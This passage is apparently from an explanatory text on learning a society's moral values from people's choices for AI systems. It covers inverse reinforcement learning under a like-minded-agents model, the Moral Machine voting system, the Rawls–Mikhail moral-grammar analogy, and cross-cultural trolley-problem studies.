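If 22 percent of people choose the balanced plan and 39 percent choose each of wishes-first and safety-first, only the first row fits. Wishes-first and safety-first are equally popular, which implies that the two underlying weights are equal. If the society had no underlying preference, 6 percent would still choose the balanced plan by chance, so a share of 22 percent implies that both weights are positive. The algorithm would therefore recommend the balanced plan, worth 2. A plurality vote, in which the plan with the most supporters wins, would select one of the others, worth 1.5, which is worse than even the mixture.

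To find the weights, the algorithm minimizes

−Σ Q̃_k log Q(w)_k

where Q̃_k is the observed share for plan k and Q(w)_k is the predicted share. Theorem 5.1 gives a condition under which this problem is convex, which means that an algorithm that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck in a false minimum. A person prefers plan k if their deviation satisfies a set of linear inequalities, one for each rival plan. The predicted share is the probability that a bell-curve deviation satisfies them all, and the logarithm of such a probability is concave in w. The condition in the theorem is that the differences between one plan's scores and each rival's are linearly independent, so the number of features must be at least the number of plans minus one. Three plans with two features just qualify.

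In the paper, the algorithm also checks its best plan by searching for other weights that predict the same shares but favour a different plan. If it finds any, the data don't determine which plan is best. By the pairing argument above, this shouldn't happen when the deviations follow the assumed bell curve. But if weights that favour a different plan came close to predicting the same shares, that would be a useful warning that the evidence is weak.

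Noothigattu and colleagues tested the method on 500 simulated people at a time and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. They used the care robot's scores with δ in place of 0.5, and varied δ from 0.01 to 3. When δ was below about 1, the best plan was no longer the most popular one and the plurality vote usually failed, while the algorithm found the best plan every time until δ came close to zero. In a second test they fixed δ at 1 and increased the spread of the deviations. Plurality failed once the standard deviation reached about 1. The algorithm stayed nearly perfect well beyond that point, but its performance dropped at the highest noise levels, more with 250 people than with 1,000.

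They chose these cases to be hard. They note that in randomly generated problems, the best option is very likely to be the most popular one, so counting votes works well.

The simulated people also deviated in exactly the way the algorithm assumed. The assumption about the type of noise matters much more than the assumption about its spread. Multiplying the weights and the spread by the same number changes nobody's choice, so the algorithm can find the best plan without being given the spread.

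Suppose a researcher fits the same choices with Max Entropy, which treats everyone as having the same weights and choosing each plan with probability proportional to e raised to its reward. The weights that produce shares of 22, 39 and 39 percent are then about (−1.1, −1.1). These weights imply that the society dislikes both respect for wishes and protection from harm, and they rank the balanced plan last. The random policy based on these weights still matches the average features and earns 1.61, as the matching theorem guarantees. But a robot that chose the best plan under the fitted reward function would pick wishes-first or safety-first and earn 1.5. Both models fit the data perfectly, so the researcher needs some other reason to choose between them.

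Asking people to compare plans two at a time makes the result less sensitive to the noise. In the care-home society, about 61 percent prefer the balanced plan to wishes-first, and the same share prefer it to safety-first. If every deviation is exactly as likely as its opposite, a majority will prefer whichever of two plans is better by the underlying weights, even if the noise doesn't follow a bell curve. A plurality vote fails here because it counts only first choices, and both extreme plans attract people whose second choice is the balanced one.

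### Observing people in different environments

Observing people in more than one environment also reduces the ambiguity. The theory is well developed for people who share exactly the same reward function. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider experts who take better actions more often than worse ones, so their behaviour partly reveals how much better one action is than another. Even so, observing one expert in one environment leaves one unknown number for each state, because a reward now can be traded against a reward one step later without changing the expert's behaviour.

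A second expert in a different environment provides a second set of equations for the same rewards. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two sets together determine the reward function, up to an added constant, if and only if a matrix built from the two environments has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. This condition held in all 100 of their randomly generated pairs of 18-state environments, and in a 100-state grid where the two experts' moves went wrong with different probabilities. It can hold even when only the discount factors differ.

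No number of experts is enough to recover the reward function if the environment contains something that nobody's actions affect. The care robot's patients, for example, may love sunshine for its own sake, but since they can't bring it about, nothing they do reveals how much they love it. This is often harmless. In a grid with changing wind, Rolland and colleagues couldn't recover the reward function, but after observing four experts they could still compute the best policy for new wind patterns. Knowing the reward function's features also helps. In their model of business investment with 400 states, the full reward function was unidentifiable, but once they assumed that it was a weighted sum of three given features, they recovered the weights exactly.

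These results assume complete knowledge of the experts' policies. With a finite number of observations, the rank condition may not be enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows this with a small example. The experts prefer one of two states, but in both of their environments their actions barely affect which state comes next. The two environments still satisfy the condition. Since the experts have so little control, a reward function with the sign reversed, which makes the other state the desirable one, explains their behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do decide the next state, the reversed reward leads to very poor results. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the experts' environments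 are, and prove that a learned reward transfers to any new environment if the experts' environments differ enough.

Differences in people's planning horizons add a further complication. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that if the researcher gets the discount factors wrong, the true reward function may not be among those that fit the data, even when the rank condition holds. However, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that observing less competent people alongside an optimal expert can considerably narrow the range of possible reward functions.

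Like-minded people don't share exactly the same reward function, so these methods don't apply to them directly. If researchers used them to compare the patient at home with her daughter in a hospital, they would attribute the whole difference in behaviour to the environments. To separate the effects of the environment from those of individual deviations from the shared reward function, researchers have to observe many people in each environment, or the same people in several.

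Economists have studied a similar problem, in which each consumer has their own weights and researchers want to know how those weights are distributed in the population. According to *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019), seeing people choose from every possible set of options reveals all the ordinal information about the distribution of preferences, meaning which options people prefer to others but not by how much. *Nonparametric classes for identification in random coefficients models* (2021) describes a trade-off in which the less the options' features vary, the more researchers must assume about the distribution of weights.

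For the care robot, this means a wide enough range of plans would reveal how each person trades wishes against protection. The risky fourth plan, for example, distinguishes someone with weights (2, 1) from someone with weights (10, 1). But if people always choose what is best by their own weights, no range of plans can distinguish (2, 1) from (20, 10), because both people would make the same choices. This difference affects the average of people's weights, since a person with weights (20, 10) adds ten times as much to it as one with (2, 1).

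*Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020) shows that averages and other moments of the distribution of people's weights can be recovered without assuming its shape, in models where choices also have a random component. That component can serve as a unit of measurement. If people choose perfectly, there is no such unit, so a researcher has to decide how to scale their weights before averaging them. Giving everyone's weights the same length is a decision about how much each person should count. It seems fair, but observing more people or more environments wouldn't show that it was right.

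### The Moral Machine voting system

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a different way to get from people's behaviour to a collective decision. The system used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 per person, collected in the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars. It learned a model of each person's preferences, combined these into one model, and used that model to choose among the options in a new dilemma.

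Their stated aim was to automate ethical decisions by aggregating people's opinions in the absence of agreed principles. They didn't assume that there was a right answer for people to deviate from, but the like-minded assumption would justify what their system did. According to *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023), the system gave each person a vector of weights, averaged the vectors, and picked the highest-scoring option under the average.

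If people are like-minded and their deviations have a mean of zero, the voting system, which averages people's weights and then chooses a plan, works much better than imitating them. With enough people, the average weights come very close to the underlying ones, and a care robot that used them would choose the balanced plan and earn 2. The mixture earns 1.61 because it averages people's choices, including those of people whose weights are far from the centre.

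The voting system's designers also proved that, under their model, the option with the highest average value is at least tied for first place under every common voting rule, including plurality, so the choice of rule hardly matters. The theorem doesn't cover the care-home society, where the balanced plan has the highest average value but comes last in a plurality vote. The designers' model gives each option its own independent random disturbance. In the like-minded model, the randomness is in people's weights, so the disturbances are related: a person who rates wishes-first unusually highly will tend to rate safety-first unusually low.

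The procedure also needs good estimates of each person's weights, and 14 answers per person are hardly enough for that. Later users of the data have tended to pool people by country instead. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) fits one model per country and uses the models as voters, and *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) represents each country as a single voter with 24 weights. Both keep the countries' models separate, whereas the original system merged everyone into one model.

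Averaging also brings back the problem of scale. The voting system's model assumes that everyone's answers are equally random, so it can represent an unusually consistent person only by giving them unusually large weights, which pull the average further. If two people make the same trade-off between saving passengers and saving pedestrians, the one who answers more consistently will have more influence on whom the car spares.

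## The argument from a shared moral grammar

Noothigattu and colleagues devote a single paragraph to arguing that people really are like-minded, relying on Rawls's comparison of morality to grammar. Competent speakers have grammatical rules in mind but sometimes break them because of memory lapses and distractions. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that people similarly have a common set of moral rules in mind, which their behaviour only approximates because of various limitations. If the underlying weights w* represent the common rules, each person's weights should be a noisy version of them. Noothigattu and colleagues add that work in moral psychology by John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, has validated the theory.

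### Competence and performance

The comparison relies on the distinction between competence and performance in Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is a speaker's knowledge of the rules of a language, and performance is what the speaker says or understands on a given occasion. A lecturer who loses her way in a long sentence may give a plural subject a singular verb, but she still knows English and would probably correct herself if she heard a recording. Linguists describing her competence therefore disregard such slips.

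Most of this knowledge is unconscious. In *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman observe that English speakers can shorten "is" in "Frank is foolish" but not at the end of "Frank is more foolish than Joe is". Young children never make the mistake of shortening it there, although nobody taught them the rule and few adults could state it. Hauser and colleagues call such knowledge operative, as opposed to expressed knowledge, which people can put into words. A baseball fielder who runs to where the ball will land has operative knowledge of its path, even if he doesn't know that the path is a parabola.

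Hauser and colleagues think that much moral knowledge is operative too. The psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg studied children's morality largely through the reasons children gave. But adults sometimes hold firm moral intuitions they can't adequately justify, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. The principles people state may therefore poorly describe the rules they follow. This supports inferring values from choices, as inverse reinforcement learning does.

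### Rawls's comparison

In section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls compared describing our sense of justice to describing a native speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical. In both cases people can judge an unlimited variety of new examples, and the theorist looks for principles that would produce the same judgements. A review in The New York Review of Books described the aim as finding general principles behind the seemingly unconnected beliefs of a prevailing morality, much as a linguist looks for the principles behind English word order.

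Rawls counted only considered judgements as evidence, meaning those people make in conditions where their sense of justice is likely to work well. He set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Linguists studying grammar ignore slips of the tongue for a similar reason. The algorithms of Noothigattu and colleagues learn from each person's behaviour without filtering it in this way.

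Rawls was also less committed to a single set of rules than the argument requires. He assumed without argument that, after full reflection, people's principles would be roughly the same or would divide along a few main lines. If they divide, society has several centres instead of one. He also thought that learning the principles behind our judgements of justice might lead us to revise those judgements, whereas learning a linguist's theory would rarely change anyone's sense of grammar.

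### Mikhail's rules

Mikhail turned the comparison into a detailed theory. The main claim of his book on the subject is that Chomsky's theory of universal grammar is a useful model for a theory of moral cognition, as Rawls had assumed (Mikhail, 2011, *The Basic Elements of Rawls' Linguistic Analogy*).

In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) bases the theory on two arguments. The argument for moral grammar is that people can judge endless new cases and could not have memorized a verdict for each one, so the mind must contain rules that generate verdicts from descriptions of acts. The argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus is that children acquire a moral sense faster and more easily than their experience would explain, so part of it must be innate.

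The argument for moral grammar shows at most that each person has some moral grammar, just as every speaker of Welsh or Hungarian has a grammar. It gives no reason to think these grammars are alike. The conclusion that they are alike depends on the claim about children, because whatever is innate in humans is likely to be shared.

According to Mikhail, people first convert a description of events into a structured account of what somebody did. They put the events in order, work out what caused what, identify the good and bad effects, and infer what the person intended. They then apply rules like those of criminal and tort law. One prohibits homicide, and another prohibits battery, which is purposely or knowingly causing harmful or offensive contact without the other person's consent. Mikhail also includes a principle of natural liberty, under which people may do whatever no rule forbids,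 and the principle of double effect, which permits an otherwise forbidden act if it meets four conditions.

Two versions of the trolley problem show how this works. In both, a runaway train is heading for five men who can't get out of the way. A bystander can throw a switch that sends the train onto a side track, which rejoins the main line before it reaches the five. In the "loop track" version, a heavy man is standing on the side track. Hitting him will slow the train enough for the five to escape, but will kill him. In the "man-in-front" version, a heavy object on the side track will slow the train, but a man is standing in front of the object and the train will kill him.

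In both versions the bystander makes the same movement, one man dies and five live, but the causal chain differs. Unless they have evidence to the contrary, people assume that the bystander's goal is to save the five and that he intends whatever he needs to reach it. In loop track he needs the train to hit the man, whereas in man-in-front he needs it to hit the object, and the plan would work just as well if the man jumped clear.

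In both versions he knows that the train will hit a man who hasn't consented, so throwing the switch counts as battery. It also counts as homicide. The verdict therefore depends on whether the principle of double effect excuses it:

| Condition | Loop track | Man-in-front |
|---|---|---|
| He does not intend the battery, either as a goal or as a means | Fails | Holds |
| He intends the good effect (five lives) and not the bad one (a death) | Holds | Holds |
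| The good effect outweighs the bad one | Holds | Holds |
| No morally better option is available | Holds | Holds |
| Verdict | Forbidden | Permissible |

In loop track, the person throwing the switch doesn't intend the man's death, because he needs only the collision, so the battery alone makes the act impermissible. Few people could state these conditions, so if people's judgements follow the conditions, their knowledge of them must be operative. People do approve of throwing the switch more often in man-in-front than in loop track, although they disagree about both cases.

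Mikhail assessed the evidence more cautiously than Noothigattu and colleagues, who call the theory validated. In *Universal moral grammar* he writes that no piece of evidence is conclusive, but that together the evidence provides "at least modest support" for an innate moral faculty analogous in some respects to the language faculty. Better evidence for such a faculty would still not show how people's weights are distributed.

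### The argument step by step

To get from moral grammar to like-minded people, one needs something like the following premises:

1. People share one set of moral rules.
2. Their behaviour departs from the rules because of limits that have nothing to do with morality, such as lapses of memory and attention.
3. These departures are independent of one another and have no common direction.

The conclusion is that each person's reward function is a noisy version of a single function. This conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that a weighted sum of features can represent moral rules. Mikhail's theory is mainly about people sharing rules, so the rest of the argument needs separate support.

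### Shared rules with local settings

Languages differ, which makes grammar an awkward comparison for anyone arguing that people share moral rules. Many linguists in Chomsky's tradition explain the differences with principles and parameters. Principles are the same in every language. Each parameter has a limited set of settings, and the language a child hears determines which one the child adopts. Hauser and colleagues add that some parts of language vary without such limits, though they say their analogy doesn't depend on the theory of principles and parameters.

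In his Tanner Lectures, Hauser (2008) applies the idea to morality. He argues that cultures select from options that biology provides, and so develop different rules about permissible killing, just as they develop different languages, such as Korean and French. *The Fitness of Goodness* (2007), a review of Hauser's book *Moral Minds*, gives capital punishment and abortion as examples. Some people support capital punishment and oppose abortion, and others do the reverse. On Hauser's theory, the two groups have different settings of the same principle.

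If morality works like this, pooling everyone's data is a mistake. French usually puts a noun object after the verb, while Korean puts it before. A system that learned a single word order from equal amounts of both would put the object after the verb half the time, so it would often be wrong in both languages. If groups had different moral settings, people's weights would differ by group, which the like-minded model rules out.

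A defender could reply that the assumption only has to hold within one society. French speakers don't need to share a grammar with Korean speakers, and Noothigattu and colleagues write about aligning a system with the values of society, not of all humanity. But someone must then decide who belongs to the same moral community before pooling the data. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment often live in the same neighborhood. They also think each other wrong, whereas French speakers don't think Korean word order is wrong.

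Mikhail has left open how much moral grammar varies. In slides for a lecture at the University of Pennsylvania, Mikhail (2017) describes moral judgement as innate and a property of the species, but writes "How much diversity?" next to the box for moral grammar. *Moral Nativism* (2017) finds little evidence that moral judgements follow principles and parameters. If that is right, a single set of rules is no easier to believe in, because people would still disagree about capital punishment and the analogy with language would have lost its main way of reconciling such disagreements with a common grammar.

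### Slips and values

Even if everyone has the same rules, performance errors are the wrong kind of noise for the like-minded model. In Chomsky's terms, the model describes people who have different competences and perform flawlessly. The lecturer makes a performance error when she gets her verb wrong on Tuesday, since she gets it right on Wednesday and accepts the correction. The model's noise is more like the preference of the patient who wants to walk alone. She wants to do so on both days, and she would be offended if someone corrected her.

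Taken literally, the analogy supports a different model, in which everyone has exactly the weights w* but sometimes fails to act on them. Pooled learning with the Bradley-Terry formula already assumes this, so a shared moral grammar would be a better argument for that practice than for the like-minded model. Learning would also be easier under this different model. If everyone in the care home has weights (1, 1) and carries out the balanced plan 80 percent of the time, the most popular plan is the best one.

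In the like-minded society with a standard deviation of 1, only 22 percent choose the balanced plan. If the other choices were slips, 78 percent of people would have failed to choose the plan they themselves consider best out of three. A linguist who found that a community got 78 percent of its sentences wrong would conclude that the community was speaking another language.

The noise can be read more charitably as temporary changes in how much each consideration counts. Shifts of attention, one of Chomsky's examples of irrelevant conditions, might cause such changes. A nurse with weights of (1, 1) who has just heard about a fall on another ward may act for an hour as if her weights were (1, 2), choosing exactly as the daughter would. An observer who sees each person choose only once can't tell the two apart, so the algorithm for single-state problems would work equally well for both.

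But this reading makes sense only if the deviations are small, because distraction doesn't usually make most people act against their own values. For 90 percent of people to choose the balanced plan, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.17. At that level a simple vote would find the best plan too.

Some slips also don't work like changes in weights. The earlier plan that scores 0.8 on both features would be nobody's first choice, whatever their weights. A nurse who carries it out because she misread the rota has made an ordinary mistake, but the model assigns her choice a probability of zero.

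The matching theorem still holds when people make slips, but slips add to the mixture's shortfall. In the care home they may add little, because a nurse with weights (1, 1) who chooses wishes-first by mistake one day in ten loses an average of 0.05 points a day. They could add much more where one mistake can do lasting damage, as in giving out medicines.

### Errors with a direction

Even in language, errors don't always cancel out when judgments are averaged. English grammar allows speakers to put clauses inside clauses without limit, so "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical. Most people reject it because they lose track of which animal did what. Memory limits bias everyone's judgment in the same direction, so a poll of English speakers would give the wrong answer however many people took part. Linguists classify the sentence as grammatical because they have a theory of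 the rules and an explanation of why people reject it.

Moral judgements also lean in particular directions. Martin (2012), in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, points to people's partiality towards the young, their relatives and members of their own group, and to differences between the judgements of men and women. Martin argues that Mikhail's theory can't account for these patterns, so either the theory attributes the wrong rules to people or a grammar is the wrong model of moral thinking.

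The effect of partiality on the like-minded model depends on who provides the data. Suppose the care home serves long-standing residents and newcomers to the town, and the underlying weight on benefits to each group is 1. Everyone adds 0.5 to the weight of their own group. If the groups are equally large, both weights average 1.25 and the partiality cancels out. If 90 percent of the people observed are long-standing residents, the average weights are 1.45 for long-standing residents and 1.05 for newcomers. A robot using these weights would choose to give a long-standing resident a benefit of 1 over giving a newcomer a benefit of 1.3.

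Mikhail's defenders could say that the shared grammar includes partiality. Perhaps everyone accepts the rule that people should look after their own parents first. But then people with identical rules have different weights. The daughter puts her mother first, another woman puts her own mother first, and neither has made a mistake. The like-minded model has no feature for "my mother", just as it has none for "my walk", so it would record each woman's obedience to the shared rule as a deviation.

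Another defence treats a theory of moral principles as a description of an idealized person's competence. Kürthy (2019) takes this view in *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, and argues that none of the standard objections seriously threatens the linguistic analogy. An idealized person needn't share everyone's biases. This defence may well work for the psychological theory, since a theorist looking for rules can set biased judgements aside, as linguists do with the rat sentence. But it doesn't help a system that averages the behaviour of actual people.

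Mikhail's rules also explain how people judge acts, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually relies on data about what people do. Self-interest makes this difference a problem, because people often gain by breaking moral rules, while speakers rarely gain from grammatical slips.

The motive can be innocent, as with the nurse who was too busy to accompany the patient. Suppose every nurse has weights (1, 1), but lack of time lowers the balanced plan's value to them by 0.6, leaving it at 1.4 while the alternatives are worth 1.5. No nurse would choose the balanced plan, although they all think it is best for the patient, and although a robot would have the time.

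Researchers could add the nurse's time to the list of features, then leave it out when programming the robot. That would work in this case, but someone has to decide which considerations are moral, and they can't learn this from the nurses' behaviour. Alternatively, researchers can ask people about situations in which they have nothing to gain, such as the hypothetical accidents in the Moral Machine experiment. The answers are closer to Rawls's considered judgements, though people can be partial to their own group even when only answering questions.

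### Verdicts and weights

A moral grammar sorts acts into forbidden, permissible and obligatory, while a reward function ranks all of them. If the robot carries out the safety-first plan by holding the patient back at the door, Mikhail's prohibition of battery applies, because she hasn't consented to the contact. No obvious rule forbids letting her go alone, or keeping her company if she agrees. Both plans would then be permissible, and the grammar wouldn't rank them. People could share all of Mikhail's rules and still differ in how they balance her wishes against her protection, which is what the weights are supposed to describe.

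The rules also differ in how the number of people saved affects the verdict. A weighted sum can reproduce the verdicts in the two trolley cases if it counts each life saved as 1 and each death as −1, and subtracts a penalty b when a person is used as a means. Throwing the switch is then worth 4 in man-in-front and 4 − b in loop track, so any b above 4 gives the right verdicts. But if the train threatens a hundred people, b has to exceed 99. Under Mikhail's principle, throwing the switch in loop track fails the first condition however many people it saves.

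If the weights are noisy, the difference can be measured. Suppose b is normally distributed across people, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. About 31 percent would approve of throwing the switch in loop track to save five people, and about 98 percent would approve if it saved ten. If people instead follow the rule and differ only through random slips, approval should be about the same in both cases.

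The contrast between rules and weighted sums isn't absolute. The principle of double effect requires that the good effect outweigh the bad one, and Mikhail's later formal model includes a calculus of risk from tort law. A weighted sum with a large enough penalty can also imitate a strict rule as long as the stakes have an upper limit. Kürthy argues that people's judgements conform to one of the proposed rules, that nobody ought to do what they can't do. A Markov decision process already satisfies this rule, because a policy never selects an unavailable action.

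The grammar fits more naturally into the features than into the weights. To penalize the bystander in loop track for using a person as a means, people must first recognize that the bystander is doing so. Mikhail explains this recognition by describing how people convert events into causes and intentions. If everyone does this in the same way, they would give the same acts the same scores, which would support the like-minded model's assumption that everyone's weights attach to the same features. But two people may agree that the bystander uses the man as a means and disagree about how bad that is.

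### Learned or innate

Much of the criticism of moral grammar concerns its claim that morality is innate. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate?*, accepts that people everywhere have moral rules but thinks the rules aren't innate, or at least haven't been shown to be. Ron Mallon, in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out*, a commentary on Hauser and colleagues, considers their research worthwhile but finds no evidence of a specialized moral faculty.

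Other critics explain moral judgement through abilities that also serve other purposes. Martin lists the philosopher Shaun Nichols among them. Nichols and colleagues later argued that children could learn a distinction like the one between doing harm and allowing it from ordinary evidence. If every forbidden act a child hears about is something a person did, never a harm someone merely let happen, a sensible learner will conclude that the rule covers only what people do, because the lack of other examples would be a strange coincidence if the rule were broader. This weakens the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. *Moral Nativism* takes a middle position, arguing that the ease with which people learn moral rules suggests that the brain is somehow prepared to learn them.

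The like-minded assumption doesn't depend on whether moral grammar is innate, because people can also share what they have learned. For example, nobody is born knowing that the plural of "mouse" is "mice", yet almost all adult English speakers agree on it.

The like-minded-agents assumption doesn't depend on people having moral rules. *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* names moral grammar as one of three theories that dominated the field between about 2000 and 2010. Another is the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's, in which a moral judgement comes from an intuitive emotional reaction and reasoning mostly justifies it afterwards. In the third, Joshua Greene's, emotion and deliberate reasoning both produce judgements and can conflict. If either of these two theories is right, Noothigattu and colleagues lose their argument for the assumption, but people with similar emotional reactions might still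 have similar weights.

Whether values are innate affects how widely a learned reward function would apply. A system could learn innate values in one country and use them in another, or use them a century later. But if people acquire their values from those around them, the values hold only where they are taught and may change with the next generation.

Learning from others also makes people's deviations less likely to be independent. Children who grow up with the same parents, schools and churches can pick up the same mistakes. *Le langage et son acquisition* (2008) reports on a Paris seminar that led to an article by Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob disputing the linguistic analogy. The report grants that moral intuitions are partly automatic and biologically determined, but holds that they interact deeply with beliefs that depend on a person's social background. If so, two neighbours'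 deviations will tend to be more alike than two strangers', and a system that learns from one neighbourhood will mistake some of its habits for everyone's values.

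## Whether people's moral judgements share one pattern

If people are like-minded, knowing someone's country, sex or party shouldn't help to predict the weights behind their moral judgements. If deviations from the shared values also follow a bell curve, people's weights should cluster around a single peak.

Researchers rarely measure weights, though. They usually ask people to choose, approve or rank, and people with very different weights can give the same answers. The nurse and the patient both think the balanced plan is better than safety-first, but they want different plans. Patients with weights (2, 1) and (10, 1) even rank all three plans in the same order. People with very different weights could therefore agree completely when ranking values such as kindness, security and power in a survey. Only agreement on how much each consideration counts would directly support a shared w*.

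### Three trolley studies

Much of the evidence for a shared moral grammar comes from trolley problems. Mikhail tested twelve of them, and Martin reports the results for the four that matter most to the theory. In the switch case, a bystander can turn the train onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. About 90 percent of people approved of throwing the switch. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the train's path, and about 10 percent approved of pushing him. The man-in-front and loop track cases described earlier split people more evenly, with 62 percent approving in man-in-front and 48 percent in loop track.

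Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put versions of the same four cases to about 5,000 visitors to a website. They measured approval using only the first case each person judged, so that earlier cases couldn't influence the answer. To look for a group that didn't share the overall pattern, they divided people by age, sex, religion, education, ethnicity, nationality or training in moral philosophy. They compared switch with footbridge in 36 groups and man-in-front with loop track in 16. In every group, approval was significantly higher for the case where the death was a side effect.

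This is good evidence that many kinds of people respond to the difference, at least among visitors to an English-language website about morality. About 84 percent of those in the first comparison were American. But the test checked only which case people approved of more often, not by how much. People in their twenties approved of man-in-front 25 percentage points more often than loop track, and people in their forties only 9 points more often, yet both groups count as confirming the pattern. Some of that contrast may be chance, since each group had only a few hundred members.

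Such group differences can change from one study to the next, as the data on men and women show. Martin argues that a single moral grammar can't easily explain why 85 percent of men but only 60 percent of women approved of throwing the switch in one of Mikhail's studies. That study was small, and in the much larger sample of Hauser and colleagues, 88 percent of men and 90 percent of women approved. In the loop track case, Mikhail found that 54 percent of men and 45 percent of women approved, whereas in the larger sample 49 percent of men and 61 percent of women did.

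The widest survey is that of Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. They analysed the answers of 70,000 people who visited the Moral Machine website and judged the switch, loop track and footbridge cases in one of ten languages. In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice the one person in the switch case, less willing in loop track and least willing in footbridge. The averages from the three studies are:

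| Case | Mikhail | Hauser and colleagues | Awad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | about 90% | 89% | 81% |
| Man-in-front | 62% | 72% | not asked |
| Loop track | 48% | 56% | 72% |
| Footbridge | about 10% | 11% | 51% |

The order is the same in each study, but approval of pushing the man differs by 40 points between the two large ones. Awad and colleagues point to research that found growing acceptance of such sacrifices over recent decades, reaching 45 to 60 percent among people born after 1990. Of the roughly 20,000 people in their own sample who gave their details, three quarters were under 32 and three quarters were men. Younger people were also more approving in the earlier data, where 21 percent of people under 20 approved of the push, compared with 6 percent of people in their fifties.

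The two studies also asked different questions. Hauser and colleagues asked whether the act was morally permissible, while Awad and colleagues asked what the bystander should do and had everyone answer all three cases. It's hard to say how much each of these differences affected the results. A general rise in willingness to sacrifice one person for five can't fully explain the change, because approval in the switch case was lower in the later study. Whatever the cause, a system that learned from the first sample how strongly people object to pushing someone would have misjudged the second.

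### What a common order shows

Awad and colleagues conclude that basic cognitive processes probably explain the common order better than cultural norms do. That seems reasonable, but countries can share an order and still have very different weights.

Suppose people's general willingness to sacrifice one person for five follows a bell curve, and each case requires a certain amount of it. We can then infer how much each case requires from the averages of 81, 72 and 51 percent. In a country where the curve sits half a standard deviation lower, approval would be 65, 53 and 32 percent, and at two standard deviations lower it would be 13, 8 and 2 percent. The order of the cases never changes, although people in the last country would reject nearly every sacrifice that people in the average country accept.

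The common order does show that people in all these countries, on average, judge an act worse if it uses someone as a means or involves pushing them. In the like-minded model, we can infer the sign of a weight from this, but not its size.

The sizes seem to vary between countries. When Awad and colleagues compared countries with larger and larger samples, the gap between switch and loop track settled at a similar value everywhere. The gap between loop track and footbridge varied more among the countries with large samples. Chance differences should shrink as samples grow, so this variation is probably real. Only the footbridge case requires physical force against the victim, so countries may differ in how much weight people give to such force.

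Some of the variation is also predictable. Willingness to sacrifice was higher in countries with high relational mobility, where people can easily leave old friends and find new ones. The correlations were 0.67 for switch, 0.56 for loop track and 0.64 for footbridge, and the association remained after the researchers controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity. Their explanation is that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy, which is a bigger problem where friends are hard to replace. People in those countries might hide their real views, in which case their weights could be the same as everyone else's, or they might come to find the sacrifice unthinkable, in which case the weights would differ by country.

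Two-country comparisons are a poor guide to such differences. Awad and colleagues describe one study in which Russians were less likely to endorse sacrifice than a mixed group of Americans, Canadians and Britons, and a larger study that found no such difference between Russians and Americans. Their own data confirm that Americans are much more willing than Chinese or Japanese people to sacrifice one person. But Americans are among the most willing people in the West, and the Chinese and Japanese are among the least willing in the East. Treating these countries as typical exaggerates the difference between East and West and hides large differences within Asia.

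Pooling people's answers can be unsafe even though people may differ much more within countries than between them. Suppose two equally large countries have curves about half a standard deviation apart, on either side of the average. The country a person comes from then explains only about 6 percent of the variation in willingness, but 61 percent of people in the first country would push the man off the footbridge, compared with 41 percent in the second. A system that pooled their answers would find a slight majority for pushing and would act against the majority in the second country.

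### Outside industrial societies

Everyone in the 42-country survey could read one of ten major languages and use the internet. *Small-scale utilitarianism* (Winking and Koster, 2021) studied a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people in Nicaragua, most of whom grow their own food. The study used trolley cases and versions with a cattle stampede, in which a man could close a gate to redirect the herd or push someone off a fence into its path.

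In the first study, 95 adults said what they would do. In the trolley versions, 94 percent would throw the switch and 78 percent would push the man, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 32 answers to each case. In the stampede versions, 94 percent would close the gate and 62 percent would push, a statistically significant difference. Nearly all these figures are higher than those from any of the 42 countries. In the second study, 120 adults rated the decision to sacrifice one person on a five-point scale. The ratings for pushing were slightly lower, but not significantly so, and in every scenario at least 60 percent called the sacrifice good or very good.

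The second study also tested whether people think it worse to cause a death than to let it happen. In one scenario, a man calls someone into the path of a truck, which saves five others. In another, he keeps quiet while the person walks into its path. The villagers rated calling out no worse than keeping quiet. An earlier study of a Maya community in Mexico also found no difference, although people there thought both were bad and the Nicaraguan villagers thought both were good. A distinction that matters to people in industrial countries therefore seems to matter little or not at all in these two communities. With about 60 answers per scenario, however, Winking and Koster could have missed a small effect.

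Some evidence also suggests that moral judgements are similar across societies. *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, 2006) describes preliminary work by Frank Marlowe among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Marlowe replaced the trolley with stampeding elephants, and 12 of the 15 Hadza gave the same answers as most people who responded online. Fifteen people are too few to establish a universal pattern.

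Different answers don't always mean different values, either. Winking and Koster discuss a study of the Yali in Papua, Indonesia, who rarely chose to sacrifice the one man. The study's researchers thought this was largely because the Yali feared his relatives would take revenge. Suppose a villager expects the revenge to kill five more people. Intervening would then save five people but lead to six deaths, so a villager who cared only about the number of deaths would not intervene.

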